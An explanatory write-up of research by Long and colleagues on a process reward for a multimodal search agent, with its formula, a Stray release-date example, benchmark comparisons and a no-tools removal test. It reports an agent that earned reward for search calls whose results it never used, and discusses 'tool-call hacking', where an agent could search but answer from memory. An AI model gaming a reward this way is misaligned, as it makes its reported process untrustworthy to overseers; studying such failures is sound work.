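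For each training question, a stronger model looks at the agent's early attempts and writes a list of necessary steps. Each step has a goal, a tool and a piece of information that the agent should extract. During training, a judge decides two things about each call: whether it was aimed at an unfinished goal, and whether the reasoning afterward contains the required information. If there are N steps on the list, the reward for the process is

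(0.7 × facts extracted + 0.3 × goals targeted − 0.3 × off-target calls − 0.1 × repeated calls) / N

Half of this is added to the rewards for the answer and the format.

In one example, a user shows a picture of the video game *Stray* and asks when it comes to the Nintendo Switch. The only necessary step is finding the release date, November 19, 2024. The agent trained with the full reward searches once, reads the date and answers, for a reward of (0.7 + 0.3)/1 = 1. An agent trained only to aim its calls well finds the date with its first search, then searches eight more times before giving the same answer. Under the full reward, the extra searches would incur a total penalty between 0.8 and 2.4, depending on whether the judge treated them as repeated or off-target.

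The agent that made nine searches was trained with a process reward that covered well-aimed calls but not the extraction of information. During training, this reward rose while the agent's answers got worse. It ended with 34.6% accuracy on search questions and 5.4 calls per question across all the benchmarks, compared with 59.4% and 1.5 for the agent trained with the full reward. Long and colleagues say that the agent was earning credit for calls whose results it never used. This isn't quite tool-call hacking, because the agent's answers were often wrong, but it shows that a reward for intermediate steps, too, can encourage empty calls.

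Across seven benchmarks, the final agent averaged 70.3%, against 68.3% for the best earlier agent, SenseNova-MARS-8B. It also made fewer calls on search questions, 1.9 against 2.5. The clearest benefit of the process reward is less wasted searching, and most of the accuracy may not come from it. An agent rewarded only for its answers and format averaged 69.6%, against 69.7% for a matching agent with the full reward, but it made twice as many calls (3.1 against 1.5). This comparison is rough because the answer-only agent trained on about half as many examples.

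An agent can waste fewer calls without relying more on each result. Long and colleagues had a judge label the calls in 300 runs per agent. It classed 78.8% of the new agent's calls as both necessary and used, against 69.0% for SenseNova-MARS-8B. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer repeated calls and better choice of tools. The new agent ignored useful evidence from 3.8% of its calls, and the older one from 2.2%. Each figure represents fewer than 20 calls, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reward reduced this kind of failure.

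The second judgment, as formally defined, compares the agent's reasoning with the information the agent should have found. An agent that already knew the release date could therefore search, write the date from memory and earn full credit.

Long and colleagues ran a removal test on the trained agent, giving it the same 2,317 questions without its tools. Overall accuracy fell from 68.8% to 51.8%. On MMSearch, where answers usually depend on outside facts, it fell from 63.7% to 14.6%. On V*, which tests the perception of small details in an image, it fell only from 90.6% to 86.9%, as expected when the image itself contains the answer.

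The counts for individual questions give a better idea of how much the agent needed its tools. Across the four search benchmarks, it answered about 622 questions correctly with tools, and about 231 of those (37%) correctly without them. Something the tools returned very probably made the difference on the other 63%. We can't tell whether the agent read or ignored its results on the 37% it also answered without tools, and these are the questions on which tool-call hacking could occur. We also can't attribute the agent's dependence on tools to the reward, because the answer-only agent wasn't tested without tools and might have lost just as much.
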